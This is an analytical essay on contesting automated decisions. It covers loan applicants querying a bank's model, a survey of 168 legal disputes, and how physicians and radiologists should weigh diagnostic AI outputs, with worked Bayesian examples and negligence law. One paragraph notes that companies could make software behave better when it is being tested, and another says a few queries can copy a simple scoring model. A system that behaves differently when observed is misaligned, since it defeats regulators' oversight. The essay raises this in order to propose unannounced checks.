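If the applicant can prove that the second entry is a duplicate, she has grounds for reversal. The result for the larger loan shows only that there is an error somewhere nearby, but it might justify a review. Under Stewart's proposal, an applicant could appeal if any harmless change moved her across the threshold, and the company would have to justify the difference. He imagines Maria, aged 58, whose hiring score rises from 0.42 to 0.71, above the threshold of 0.60, when she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011. The employer would have to explain why the year matters.

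Queries can even reveal a false record to an applicant who has not seen her file. If Nadia knows which details the model uses, enters all of them truthfully and gets an estimate of 0.84, she knows that the bank holds something different.

Nadia may also not know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare an applicant like her to a patient with an unexplained headache, who knows her own habits but not which of them matter. A good physician asks the right questions, and Huang and Grote want caseworkers to do the same for applicants. A caseworker who had seen many refusals might tell Nadia to look for duplicated debts before she used up her queries on her job title.

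Limiting the number of queries helps protect the privacy of people whose data was used to train the model, because answers can reveal information about them. It also helps protect the company from people who want to copy the model. Stewart calculates that 50 queries would cover less than 1 per cent of the possible decisions when there are 10 to 50 inputs, but that percentage is not a reliable measure of protection against copying. Logistic regression, a common method in credit scoring, adds up weighted inputs and turns the total into a probability. In its basic form, a model with 20 numerical inputs has 21 unknown numbers, and 21 well-chosen queries would reveal all of them if the answers were exact probabilities. A more complex model would be much harder to copy. The bank could make copying harder by rounding its answers or returning only "approve" or "refuse", but Nadia would then learn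 less too.

Applicants might also exploit what they learn. Nadia could ask for 500 more and get the loan without being any more likely to repay it. The bank should fix that flaw in any case, and it can ask for documents to stop people lying about their income or debts. Huang and Grote worry that privileged people would be better at such manipulation, which could deepen inequality. Stewart replies that testers have sent matched applicants to American landlords since 1968 without widespread gaming. The comparison is imperfect because those testers wanted to detect discrimination, not rent the flats. Stewart also recognises that companies could cheat by making their software behave better during tests, and proposes unannounced checks by regulators.

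To estimate the cost, Stewart uses American credit reports, which about 4 per cent of consumers dispute each year. That is roughly 8 million disputes at 5 to 10 dollars each, or 40 to 80 million dollars. But these disputes are routine, and if a caseworker spent two hours on each one at 50 dollars an hour, the total would be 800 million. Huang and Grote leave open how much cost is acceptable. It would be sensible to start by showing applicants their files and rerunning corrected applications, which costs little, and to keep caseworkers for cases this does not resolve.

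Freiesleben and his colleagues argue that the GDPR may already cover new evidence, under the right to express a point of view, and queries and disagreement among models, under the right to meaningful information. The CJEU has not gone that far. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, it required an explanation of the procedure but not an opportunity to test it.

### What 168 legal disputes show about access to evidence

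Queries would remove only one of the five obstacles Stewart identifies, which is having an explanation but no evidence to test it against. He considered lack of evidence the main obstacle in about three quarters of the 168 disputes he surveyed and lack of reasons the main obstacle in only 7 per cent, although people who receive no reasons may never start a dispute.

The survey covers employment, housing, health care, criminal justice, public benefits, credit and online platforms. These are the results for the 120 disputes that had ended:

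| Access to evidence | Successful | Unsuccessful |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 |
| Partial | 56 | 2 |
| None | 1 | 10 |

The six cases that failed despite full access all concerned online platforms. Stewart attributes the failures to Section 230, an American law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post, and so can defeat a claim even when the evidence is good.

Stewart also tested whether good explanations could replace evidence. People who had evidence succeeded 94 per cent of the time, whether they had a detailed explanation or none. Four people had detailed explanations but no evidence, and all four lost. This fits the argument that an explanation alone would not have helped Nadia, but four cases are very few.

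Stewart was the only coder. He coded 50 cases again after two weeks and gave 47 of them the same level of access, which shows that he was consistent but not that another coder would agree. The selection effects he acknowledges could arise because lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, because judges may grant access more readily when a claim looks strong, or because people who obtain evidence and find nothing may give up before a ruling. In borderline cases, he also counted a specific, testable claim as partial access. This could produce an association between access and success even if access made no difference, because vague claims are more likely to fail anyway.

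The records are also inconsistent. In his text, Stewart describes three claims, including one against the property company Redfin, as failing despite access to evidence, but in his case list he records them as having no access. By that list, 1 of 14 claims without access succeeded, instead of 1 of 11. The pattern still holds, but three of the failures on the list were claims against Uber and Lyft that ended because of arbitration agreements rather than a lack of evidence.

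Successes in the survey include settlements of at least 50,000 dollars, court orders and findings by regulators, so a success does not necessarily mean that anyone reversed a decision. Stewart counts CK's case against Dun & Bradstreet as a success with full access, although the CJEU gave CK a right to an explanation and not a phone contract. Government agencies, which can compel companies to hand over evidence, account for many of the other successes. Nadia's complaint would probably never appear in such a survey, because applying to another bank costs much less than suing this one.

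## A physician who disagrees with a diagnostic system

Nadia could question the bank's refusal but not reverse it. A physician can override diagnostic software, although she may know no more about its model than Nadia knew about the bank's. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) begins with a CT scan that a physician judges to be normal and an AI system marks as abnormal. Suppose the physician is called Ruth and the system gives no reasons. Her patient may go home with an untreated disease if she wrongly overrides the system, or have unnecessary tests or treatment if she wrongly follows it.

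### The argument for deferring

Ruth might reason as follows.

1. Over many scans, the system is right more often than I am.
2. We disagree about whether this scan is normal, so exactly one of us is right.
3. So the system is more likely to be right about this scan.
4. I should act on whichever view is more likely to be right.
5. So I should defer to the system whenever we disagree.

There is good evidence for the first step in some narrow tasks. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) cites studies in which software outperformed experts at reading mammograms and at detecting ovarian cancer on ultrasound. It also cites research in which widely used hospital models missed up to two-thirds of critical injuries. Pozzi and colleagues think many claims of superiority are inflated.

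Berz adds that a system that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform Ruth. If the system reads 90 per cent of scans correctly and Ruth reads 93 per cent correctly, and their errors are independent, she is right in 60 per cent of their disagreements, even if the average physician at her hospital reads only 80 per cent correctly.

Suppose, however, that Ruth is right about 80 per cent. Over 1,000 scans, the system is right about 900 and she is right about 800. The scans on which they agree add equally to both totals, so the difference of 100 comes entirely from their disagreements. If they disagree about *d* scans, the system is therefore right about

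(*d* + 100) / 2

of them. The accuracy figures do not determine *d*, which depends on how far the two make the same mistakes. If their errors are independent, the system alone is right about 0.9 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 180 scans and Ruth alone about 0.1 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 80, which makes 260 disagreements.

| Disagreements per 1,000 scans | System right | Ruth right | System's share | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
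| 120 | 110 | 10 | 92% | 90 |
| 260 (independent errors) | 180 | 80 | 69% | 20 |
| 300 | 200 | 100 | 67% | 0 |

The third step of the argument is true on average, since the system is right in at least two-thirds of the disagreements in every row. But Ruth should defer much more readily if the system is right in 92 per cent of disagreements than if it is right in 67 per cent, and the two accuracy figures are consistent with either rate. Her hospital could narrow the range by counting how often she and the system disagree, which it can do without knowing who was right.

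### When only the system finds something

Ruth knows that she called the scan normal and the system called it abnormal. Knowing this, and not just that they disagree, can greatly change the odds that she is right.

Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 scans are abnormal. The system detects 90 of these and raises a false alarm on 90 of the 900 normal scans. Ruth detects 60 and raises a false alarm on 160. Their overall accuracy is still 90 and 80 per cent. If their errors are independent among the abnormal scans and among the normal ones, the 260 disagreements divide like this:

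| Who reports an abnormality | Scan abnormal | Scan normal | System right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the system | 36 | 74 | 33% |
| Only Ruth | 6 | 144 | 96% |

When the system reports an abnormality and Ruth does not, she is right two times out of three, although she is less accurate than the system overall. Most scans are normal, so even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms. Berz gives a well-known example of the same effect, in which 1 per cent of women screened have breast cancer, and a mammogram detects 90 per cent of cancers but also gives a positive result to 9 per cent of healthy women. A woman with a positive result then has only about a 9 per cent chance of having cancer. Physicians often estimate a far higher chance.

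The result depends on the patients. If half of a clinic's scans were abnormal and the rates of detection and false alarms stayed the same, the system would be right in 81 per cent of the cases where it alone reported an abnormality. Ruth therefore needs to know how common the disease is among patients like hers and how often each kind of error occurs, and a hospital can give her these figures without inspecting the model.

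The fourth step is also mistaken, because the more probable view is not always the one to act on. A one-in-three chance of an abnormality is too high to send most patients home. Suppose that missing an abnormality does ten times as much harm as an unnecessary follow-up test. Ignoring the 110 warnings that only the system gave would miss 36 abnormalities and do 360 units of harm, while testing all 110 patients would do 74 units, one for each unnecessary test. Ruth can reasonably believe that the scan is normal and still order the test. When she alone sees an abnormality, the system in this example is almost certainly right, so she has much less reason to test.

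### Peers, gurus and authorities

Philosophers have mostly considered human advisers when asking how much an adviser's disagreement should change a person's mind. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) distinguishes treating an adviser as a guru, which means deferring to her completely, from treating her as a peer, whose conclusions should count as much as one's own. He calls the rule for peers the equal weight view.

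Elga defends giving an equally good reader's judgment the same weight as one's own by arguing that the alternative has an absurd consequence. Suppose that Ruth and her colleague David read scans equally well and disagree about 20 of them. If Ruth gives her own reading a 70 per cent chance of being right each time, simply because it is hers, she should expect to have been right about 14 of the 20. She could then conclude that she is the better reader, even though nobody has checked any of the scans.

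Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, starts from the fact that people have limited evidence and do not always respond to it well, so disagreement gives them a chance to correct themselves. In an example based on his, two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic split a restaurant bill and get different shares. Each should be less confident in their answer until they have checked the sum.

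A principle called Independence supports this kind of concession. As *From Independence to Conciliationism* formulates it, a person assessing someone else's opinion should not rely on the reasoning behind her own. Ruth therefore can't dismiss the system's output by arguing that the scan is normal, because that is the point in dispute. She could dismiss it, without knowing how the model works, because the image was blurred, or because nobody had tested the system on children and her patient is six.

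Some philosophers reply that the evidence about the scan itself is what matters. If Ruth has read it correctly, it supports her conclusion however many people disagree. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* says that such steadfast views let people trust themselves but risk becoming dogmatic. They also give Ruth little practical help, since a physician who has misread a scan usually feels that she has read it correctly. *More hope for conciliationism* treats as unsettled whether evidence about one's own reliability should change one's beliefs about the original question, but argues that if it should, one should probably concede something to peers. Ignoring such evidence would be hard to justify when a patient's treatment depends on the answer.

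The system is not Ruth's peer, though. It has a different track record and may have different evidence. Pozzi and colleagues also point out that philosophers define peers partly by qualities such as intelligence and freedom from bias, which hardly apply to software. The friends at the restaurant can go through the sum together and find the mistake, and Ruth and David can do the same with a scan, but the system gives Ruth no reasoning to check.

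The guru model fits no better. According to Elga, someone with a guru should believe roughly what she expects the guru would believe if he had her extra evidence. If Ruth knows that her patient once had lung surgery, she would have to predict what the system would report if its input included the surgery. She cannot do this without some idea of how such facts affect its output, so even complete deference requires some understanding of the system.

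Other philosophers describe experts as epistemic authorities. Under Arnon Keren's definition, an authority's belief gives other people a reason to disregard their own relevant evidence. Pozzi and colleagues quote this definition and prefer it to Linda Zagzebski's better-known one, which depends on intellectual virtues and so is harder to apply to software.

Ruth would lose useful information if she disregarded her own reading of the scans, even though she is less accurate than the system. In the example above, the system reports an abnormality in 180 scans and is right in half of those cases. If Ruth treated it as an authority, she would put the chance of an abnormality at 50 per cent whatever she saw. But of the 70 scans that she also calls abnormal, 54 (77 per cent) are abnormal, compared with 33 per cent of the 110 that she calls normal.

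This favours treating the output as one piece of evidence among others, as Pozzi and colleagues also recommend. Berz cites a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of written cases that supports this approach. Groups of AI systems were more accurate than 85 per cent of the doctors, but groups that combined humans and AI did better than either alone, because humans and AI made different mistakes. Written cases leave out much of what happens in a clinic, so the gain in practice could be larger or smaller.

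The best argument for giving the system authority is that people may weigh evidence badly. If Ruth overrates her own judgment and ignores warnings she should have investigated, she might do better to follow a simple rule of deferring to the system than to judge each case herself. This argument depends on how physicians perform in practice, so better figures or training could weaken it.

### Reliable systems without reasons

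According to reliabilism, a theory in epistemology, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer cannot explain the process. Someone can know the temperature from a thermometer without knowing why the liquid rises. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma applied this approach to opaque medical systems in 2021. Pozzi and colleagues describe Durán and Jongsma's proposal as a search for indicators of reliability outside the algorithm, which can justify a physician in believing the algorithm's output even though nobody has explained it.

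This is a strong argument against letting Ruth ignore the system merely because it is opaque. If the system has done well in careful tests on patients like hers, its output is evidence even without an explanation.

But a single output belongs to many groups of cases, and its reliability depends on which group one chooses. In the example, the system is right on about 90 per cent of all scans, about 50 per cent of those it calls abnormal, and about 33 per cent of those it calls abnormal and Ruth calls normal. The narrowest group for which the hospital has enough data is usually the best guide. If the hospital has figures only for all scans, a reliabilist can tell Ruth that the system deserves some trust, but not whether to trust it over her own reading, which also comes from a fairly reliable process.

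### Deferring, overruling or asking a colleague

Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens discussed a similar case in 2020, in which a dermatologist and an algorithm classify a skin lesion differently and with similar confidence. They thought deferring to the algorithm would seem reasonable because developers had probably trained and validated it on the opinions of several expert clinicians. A dermatologist who disagrees with it may be disagreeing with several colleagues at once. This is a good reason to reconsider, although an algorithm can also learn those colleagues' shared mistakes. But Grote and Berens also thought it hard to decide how much weight the output deserves without knowing how the algorithm produced it, and they worried that physicians might stop proposing rare diagnoses if an algorithm could contradict them.

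Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch went further in 2021, arguing that a physician who meets her obligations as a thinker will align her verdict with that of a superior system, even though this conflicts with patient-centred medicine. They allowed that practical know-how might excuse her for departing from the system's verdict. Pozzi and colleagues object that this treats a trained eye as inferior from the start. The objection is sound in Ruth's case. Her reading of normal lowers the chance of an abnormality from 50 to 33 per cent, so it is evidence about the patient and she needs no excuse for using it.

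Rules on human oversight usually give the physician the final decision. The EU's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to disregard or reverse its output, and the American Medical Association wants a human to be able to intervene in nearly all medical decisions. Pozzi and colleagues criticize such rules for not specifying when overriding is appropriate. A power to override doesn't require such guidance, but without it, one physician may override a reliable system out of dislike for algorithms while another never overrides at all.

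In 2022, Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel proposed a "rule of disagreement", under which a second physician must give an opinion if an autonomous diagnostic system contradicts the physician in charge. They argued that a physician can exchange reasons and share responsibility with another physician but not with a machine.

The rule can also be more accurate than deference. Suppose David, who also reads 80 per cent of scans correctly, decides the 260 disagreements between Ruth and the system. If his errors are independent of theirs, he gets 208 right, compared with 180 if Ruth always defers and 80 if she never does. But physicians with similar training tend to find the same scans difficult. If David misreads 40 per cent of the scans that Ruth misreads and 15 per cent of the others, he is still 80 per cent accurate overall, but he gets only 176 of the disagreements right, slightly fewer than the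 system's 180. It would help if David read each scan before hearing Ruth's opinion.

Pozzi and colleagues object that some conditions need treatment too quickly for a second opinion, and that the second physician may disagree with both the first physician and the system. They also doubt that the second physician will be free of the first one's biases. These objections limit the second-opinion rule, but they don't show that it would fail for a scan that can wait a few hours.

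The rule also assumes that agreement needs no further checking. Jongsma and Sand objected to this in 2022, arguing that the burden of proof should be symmetrical, because a physician and a system can agree and both be wrong. A low rate of disagreement can therefore be a sign of shared mistakes. If Ruth and the system disagree about 120 scans in 1,000, a second physician who settled every disagreement correctly would still leave 90 scans that Ruth and the system had both misread.

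But Pozzi and colleagues go too far when they call it unwarranted to demand more justification after a disagreement than after an agreement. If the errors are independent, 97 per cent of the agreed readings are correct, and even with 90 shared mistakes, 90 per cent are. When two readers disagree about whether a scan is normal, one of them must be wrong. A hospital should therefore spend most of its effort on disagreements and check a random sample of agreements.

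Some philosophers would not yet call Ruth's conflict with the system a meaningful disagreement. They exclude conflicts caused by a physician's slip, such as copying the wrong treatment history, or by a software malfunction. They count the remaining conflicts as meaningful only if the physician can understand how the system reached its suggestion. She should then have reasons for rejecting it, as she would with a colleague's opinion, but she keeps the final decision and the responsibility.

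This is a sensible account of what a productive disagreement requires, but using it to decide which outputs to take seriously would be dangerous. If the software gives a warning with no explanation, Ruth cannot tell without investigating whether it has malfunctioned or found a tumour she missed.

### What reasons would add

Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, explain what a physician gains when she can see why a system made its recommendation. In their example, a physician prefers one treatment and the system recommends another. She discovers that the system relied partly on the patient's ethnicity, investigates, and learns of a genetic risk she had overlooked. She changes her mind and can use what she learned with later patients. In a different case, she might find that the system had relied on a spurious association and reject its advice.

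They argue that an opaque system puts the doctor in a dilemma. If the system is more accurate than she is and she trusts her own judgement, she knowingly chooses the option with the worse expected outcome. If she defers, she acts against her own convictions without knowing what is wrong with them, and may lose some of her professional integrity.

The first half of the dilemma is weaker than it looks, because the system's higher average accuracy does not mean that every override should be expected to lead to a worse result. Ruth is more likely than the system to be right about her scan. The second half is a real concern but should carry little weight, since a patient with a missed tumour would take no comfort from his physician's integrity. Ruth can often avoid the dilemma by ordering a test whose result she understands.

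Lim and colleagues claim only that transparency gives hospitals one reason to prefer a system, and that an opaque system's greater accuracy might outweigh it. They also require an explanation to describe accurately how the system works. A second program that could convincingly justify any output would be like a rhetorician hired to defend all of a doctor's decisions.

Even a faithful explanation may not help a doctor judge a recommendation. In one hypothetical case, a system recommends palliative care instead of chemotherapy for a patient named Hal, largely because he plays badminton. The badminton could reflect something about his health or an accident of the training data, and neither Hal nor his doctor can tell which. Lim and colleagues answer that developers should design better explanations and hospitals should train doctors to use them. That may work for some models, but they concede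 that a faithful explanation of the most complex ones might be beyond human understanding.

Physicians cannot always explain their own hunches either, so Zerilli and colleagues' complaint about double standards applies here too. Lim and colleagues accept that an experienced doctor may be right without being able to say why, and suggest that a transparent system could help her explain her judgment.

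### Liability for overriding the system

If Ruth overrides the system and her patient turns out to have a tumour, he might sue her for negligence. Berz, a legal scholar at Oxford, argues that under English law a doctor is not negligent merely because she did not defer to a more accurate machine. Negligence depends on whether the doctor acted reasonably, and a reasonable decision can turn out to be wrong.

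English courts start from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), which held that a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what she did. The patient in that case was severely injured during electroconvulsive therapy because nobody had given him a relaxant drug or restrained him, but medical practice varied at the time, and he lost. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney HA* (1997), the House of Lords added that the medical opinion must have a logical basis, so doctors cannot defend an outdated habit merely by showing that many of them share it.

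Berz argues that a duty to follow an output could arise only if four conditions hold:

- The use of the system is lawful, which normally requires regulatory approval.
- A body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues clinical guidance, has endorsed it.
- It suits the patient and the task.
- The physician can understand, in clinical terms, why it made the recommendation.

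Even then, a physician may depart from the output if she can give a clinical explanation. Michael Froomkin and colleagues predicted in 2019 that malpractice law would come to require the use of superior diagnostic machines in some fields. Berz accepts that professional expectations may change in this way, but she thinks accuracy alone is not enough to change them.

Ruth's system gives no reasons, so on this account she has no duty to accept its conclusion, but that does not entitle her to ignore it. Berz expects a reasonable clinician at least to engage with a confident recommendation from a validated system, and suggests that when the consequences are grave, the lack of visible reasons may itself create a duty to investigate further. A physician who follows a system blindly can also be negligent, for instance if its output contradicts the clinical signs or if it has not been tested on patients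 like hers.

The fourth condition seems too strict. Suppose good trials showed that an unexplained system was right 90 per cent of the time when it reported an abnormality and physicians saw none. A physician who sent such patients home without a test would struggle to show the logical basis that *Bolitho* requires, even if she could not interpret the output. Berz points out that approval of AI systems does not yet offer the assurance that drug trials do. This is a good reason for caution now, but it concerns the quality of testing and would no longer apply if testing improved enough.

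Ruth should also record what the system reported and why she disagreed. In *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co* (2010), an employer had failed to carry out legally required noise assessments, so the court viewed the employee's evidence more favourably. Berz thinks courts could reason similarly about missing records of AI outputs, especially where regulations require hospitals to keep them. A patient would still normally have to prove that the physician was at fault and that this caused the harm.

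### What a wrong override costs the patient

The strongest objection to giving physicians much freedom is that patients suffer when physicians are wrong. If Ruth overrode the system in all 260 disagreements, she would be wrong in 180 of them, whereas if she always deferred, she would be wrong in 80. Overriding would therefore give 100 more patients per 1,000 the wrong reading, and a court's finding that she had acted reasonably would not help them.

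Pozzi and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have hardly studied patients harmed because a physician overruled a correct output. They instead cite the Smiler rollercoaster at the Alton Towers theme park, where five people were seriously injured in 2015 after a human overruled a computerised safety system. The example shows that an override can be disastrous, but a safety system that stops a ride is an easier case than a diagnosis, because stopping the ride causes little disruption and waiting is nearly always safe.

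The objection is a reason not to override the system habitually, but it doesn't justify deferring in every case. If Ruth followed the system whenever it alone reported an abnormality, and treated those patients immediately, 74 of 110 would receive treatment for something they did not have. Investigating the warning first protects both groups better, if the test is safe and there is time for it. The law should allow this, because a physician who expected to be liable for every override that went wrong would have an incentive to treat everyone the system flagged.

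Some disagreements have no correct answer that a test could reveal. Pozzi and colleagues imagine a 75-year-old with a small clot in the lung, chronic kidney disease and a history of gastrointestinal bleeding. A system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, but the physician, Dr. Parker, recommends close monitoring without treatment. The system's advice is meant to prevent another clot and hers to prevent bleeding, and medical guidelines do not establish which danger matters more. The second step of the argument for deferring fails here because both recommendations may be defensible, or both may be poor.

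Dr. Parker might settle on a short course of blood thinners, which Pozzi and colleagues present as a way of learning from the disagreement without deferring entirely to either side. She would need a medical reason for this beyond its being a compromise, since it could expose the patient to some risk of bleeding without fully preventing another clot. The patient's wishes also count, and this patient has had bad experiences with blood thinners and fears bleeding.

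Pozzi and Jongsma, in *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, ask whether physicians should tell patients about such disagreements. Berz warns that patients cannot reasonably arbitrate between a doctor and a machine when they aren't equipped to assess either. But they often don't need to. Ruth can tell her patient that she sees nothing on the scan, that the software reported something, and that a further test would probably show which is right. He can then decide whether he wants the test without judging which of them reads scans better.

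## Radiologists who do not know what the software has taken into account

Ruth's hospital could tell her how often her system is right when it alone reports an abnormality. These figures do not show whether the system had already taken into account the fact that makes her doubt a particular report. The psychologist Paul Meehl described a simple version of this problem in 1954. A sociologist uses a formula based on facts such as age and academic subject to predict whether a professor will go to the cinema tonight. The formula gives a probability of 90 per cent, but the sociologist then learns that the professor has just broken his leg. No sensible person would stick with the formula, however good its record, because that record comes almost entirely from people who could walk to the cinema.

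The case is easy because a broken leg will almost certainly keep the professor at home and is plainly missing from the formula. Physicians more often know facts that only make an outcome somewhat more or less likely, and they may not be able to tell whether the software has already taken those facts into account.

### An alert and a blood test

The odds of a disease are the number of patients who have it divided by the number who do not, so a probability of 10 per cent means odds of 1 to 9. A likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence. It is the share of sick patients who show the evidence divided by the share of healthy patients who show it. Multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio gives the updated odds.

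Suppose that 10 per cent of Ruth's patients have a certain disease. Her system raises an alert for 90 per cent of the sick patients and 10 per cent of the healthy ones, so an alert has a likelihood ratio of 9. After an alert the odds are

1/9 × 9 = 1,

or 1 to 1, which is a probability of 50 per cent.

Ruth also has a letter from another hospital with a blood test result. This result occurs in 20 per cent of patients with the disease and 80 per cent of patients without the disease, so its likelihood ratio is 1/4. If the system never received the letter, she should multiply the odds of 1 to 1 by 1/4, which gives odds of 1 to 4, or a probability of 20 per cent. If the system did receive the letter and weighed it properly, the alert already reflects the blood test, and the probability is still 50 per cent.

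Suppose that treatment is worth its risks when the probability of disease is above 30 per cent. Ruth should then override the alert if the system did not use the result, and follow it if the system did. If *q* is the chance that the system used the result, the probability of disease is

0.5*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*) = 0.2 + 0.3*q*,

which is below 0.3 only if *q* is less than one third. If Ruth thinks it as likely as not that the system used the result, she should treat the patient, although she has a good piece of evidence that he is healthy.

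This calculation assumes that the figures fit patients like hers, that she cannot learn more in time, and that the system used either all of the result or none of it. It also assumes that if the system used the result, it left nothing for her to add. This is rarely true of a bare alert, which shows only that the patient's total score passed a threshold. A patient who passed it despite a reassuring blood test is probably close to it, so the true figure may be somewhat below 50 per cent. The alert is also evidence about *q*. A system that used the reassuring result would raise fewer alerts for patients like this one, so an alert makes it a little less likely that the system used it.

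The figure of 20 per cent also assumes that the blood test and the alert are independent given the disease. Among sick patients, those with the reassuring result must trigger the alert as often as the others do, and the same must hold among healthy patients. Some facts about a patient do not meet this condition. Suppose Ruth's patient once had lung surgery, and that the system raises a false alarm for 45 per cent of healthy patients with surgical scars while still detecting 90 per cent of the sick ones. The alert is then weaker evidence for patients with scars, with a likelihood ratio of only 2, and the probability of disease after an alert is 18 per cent even if the surgery does not make the disease any less likely.

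### What a list of inputs can settle

If the hospital gave Ruth a list of the inputs, she could check whether the blood test was on it. To see how much this could help, suppose 100 patients have both the alert and a reassuring blood test result, and the system used the result for 50 of them. Of these 50, 25 have the disease, compared with 10 of the other 50. Treating patients whose chance of disease is above 30 per cent makes sense if missing the disease does 7 units of harm and treating someone unnecessarily does 3.

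| What physicians do | Healthy patients treated | Sick patients untreated | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 35 | 245 |
| Treat everybody | 65 | 0 | 195 |
| Check the list and treat only if the system used the result | 25 | 10 | 145 |

The list reduces the harm by about a quarter compared with the best physicians could do without it, even though it does not explain how the model works. An explanation of how a neural network processes an image would not tell Ruth whether anyone had entered the letter into the patient's record. A list of inputs may therefore be more useful than an explanation of the model to a reviewer who knows a relevant fact.

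The list should include each input's value as well as its name. A radiologist who sees only "blood test" cannot tell whether the system used a result from last year or treated the result as missing.

Even a complete list of a system's inputs can mislead a radiologist, because one input may carry information about something that is not on the list. A system with no entry for diabetes may still receive a prescription for a diabetes drug, and one that receives only a scan may detect the scar from an earlier operation. The model may also give almost no weight to an input that is on the list, such as a blood test.

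The hospital could then check what share of its past patients with both the alert and the reassuring blood test turned out to have the disease. If about 20 per cent did, physicians should consider the blood test as well as the alert. If about 50 per cent did, they should not. This works even if nobody can inspect the model, but it requires enough such patients and reliable diagnoses for them. The hospital could also change an entry such as a blood test value and run the system again, as Stewart proposes for applicants. It is harder to remove a scar from a scan without changing anything else.

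### Counting the same evidence twice

A physician and a system that agree may be relying on the same evidence. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, imagine a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000. A physician and a system each detect 70 per cent of cases and wrongly flag 1 per cent of healthy people. If one of them flags a patient, the probability of disease is 6.5 per cent. If both do, and their evidence is independent, it is 83.1 per cent. But if both flags come from the same shadow on the same X-ray, the second adds no information, and the probability stays at 6.5 per cent.

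Amin and colleagues measure this overlap by the share of the system's evidence that the human already has:

λ = pieces of evidence that both have / all the system's pieces of evidence

They study people who ignore the overlap and treat the system's output as independent, a mistake economists call correlation neglect. In an illustration of their model, a physician estimates a quantity, such as the size of a tumour, from nine measurements, each with an independent error of variance 1. Her background knowledge is worth one more measurement, so the average squared error of her estimate is 1/10. The system has three measurements, some of which may be the same as hers.

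| Measurements shared | Physician alone | Physician who ignores the overlap | Physician who allows for the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.077 | 0.077 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.089 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.100 | 0.101 | 0.091 |
| 3 | 0.100 | 0.112 | 0.100 |

No error in the last column exceeds 0.100, because a physician who knows what the system has used can at worst ignore it. A physician who counts shared measurements twice does slightly worse with the system than without it when the physician also has two of the system's three measurements, and clearly worse when the physician has all three.

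A better system can reverse this. If it had nine measurements and still shared two thirds of them with her, her error would fall to 0.086 despite the double counting. Amin and colleagues find the same general pattern. When the overlap is moderate, a weak system harms the physician and a stronger one helps her. When the overlap is high, she should never combine the system's output with her own judgement in this way. They also argue that λ stays roughly constant as a system improves, if it keeps using the same kinds of data.

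They conclude that if systems keep improving and people do not learn to use them better, the system alone will eventually outperform a person assisted by it. This follows from their assumptions, but their model represents evidence as many small, similar pieces. A single fact, such as a broken leg, can outweigh many of these, and a system that lacks that fact can be badly wrong about the person however many small pieces it adds.

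### How 227 radiologists weighed the evidence

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) measured how radiologists combine their own judgment with AI predictions. They first released the results in a 2023 working paper, which they have since revised. They used CheXpert, a 2019 program that estimates the probability of various conditions from a chest X-ray, so its accuracy is now mainly of historical interest, but the findings about how radiologists reason are less likely to be out of date.

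The experiment involved 227 radiologists and the records of 324 past patients from Stanford University's healthcare system. Depending on the experimental condition, the radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the program's predictions, with the patient's history, or with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the program used.

The largest group, of 159 radiologists, saw different patients in each condition. Another 33 assessed the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between sessions so that they would forget the earlier predictions. The remaining 35 assessed 50 patients first without the predictions and then with them. In the two smaller groups, the researchers could compare each radiologist's judgement of the same patient with and without the program.

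The researchers measured accuracy against the average estimate of five experienced chest radiologists, who saw both the X-ray and the history. They counted a condition as present if that average was above 50 per cent, so a radiologist could be right about a patient and still count as wrong. Using later tests instead has its own bias, because hospitals mostly test patients whom a radiologist already suspects of having something. The main results also held under several other definitions of the standard.

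The program was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. It scored 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients, and a statistical combination of its predictions with the radiologists' own estimates scored 0.88. When the radiologists saw the predictions, the gap between their estimates and the program's shrank by 18.3 per cent, but on average their accuracy did not improve. The patient's history, by contrast, brought their estimates 4.0 per cent closer to the expert standard.

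The average combines gains and losses. Predictions helped when the program gave a condition a very low probability, and did harm when it gave a probability in the middle of the range. They also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but reduced the accuracy of those who had been confident that nothing was wrong.

To explain this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source. In the model that fitted best,

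log(reported odds) = 0.26 × log(likelihood ratio of the prediction) + 0.88 × log(odds without the prediction)

with the likelihood ratio calculated as if the prediction were independent of what the radiologist had already seen. Someone who combined the evidence correctly would use a weight of 1 for both terms, and would adjust the likelihood ratio for the overlap. The radiologists made two mistakes, because they gave the program too little weight and also ignored the overlap.

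Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a condition at 10 per cent and then sees a prediction with a likelihood ratio of 9. By this formula, she will report about 20 per cent. That is too low if the prediction is entirely new evidence, because she should then report 50 per cent. It is too high if the prediction only repeats what she had already noticed, because she should then stay at 10 per cent.

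A radiologist who ignores the overlap between their own evidence and the program's can even adjust an assessment in the wrong direction. Suppose that 15 per cent of patients have a condition and the program gives one patient a 30 per cent chance of having it. On its own, that figure suggests that the patient is more likely than average to have the condition. But if the radiologist has seen a shadow for which the program usually gives 60 per cent, the lower figure is a reason to doubt that the patient has it. In 22.5 per cent of the assessments, the correct adjustment and the one that ignored the overlap went in opposite directions, and in these cases the predictions made the radiologists less accurate.

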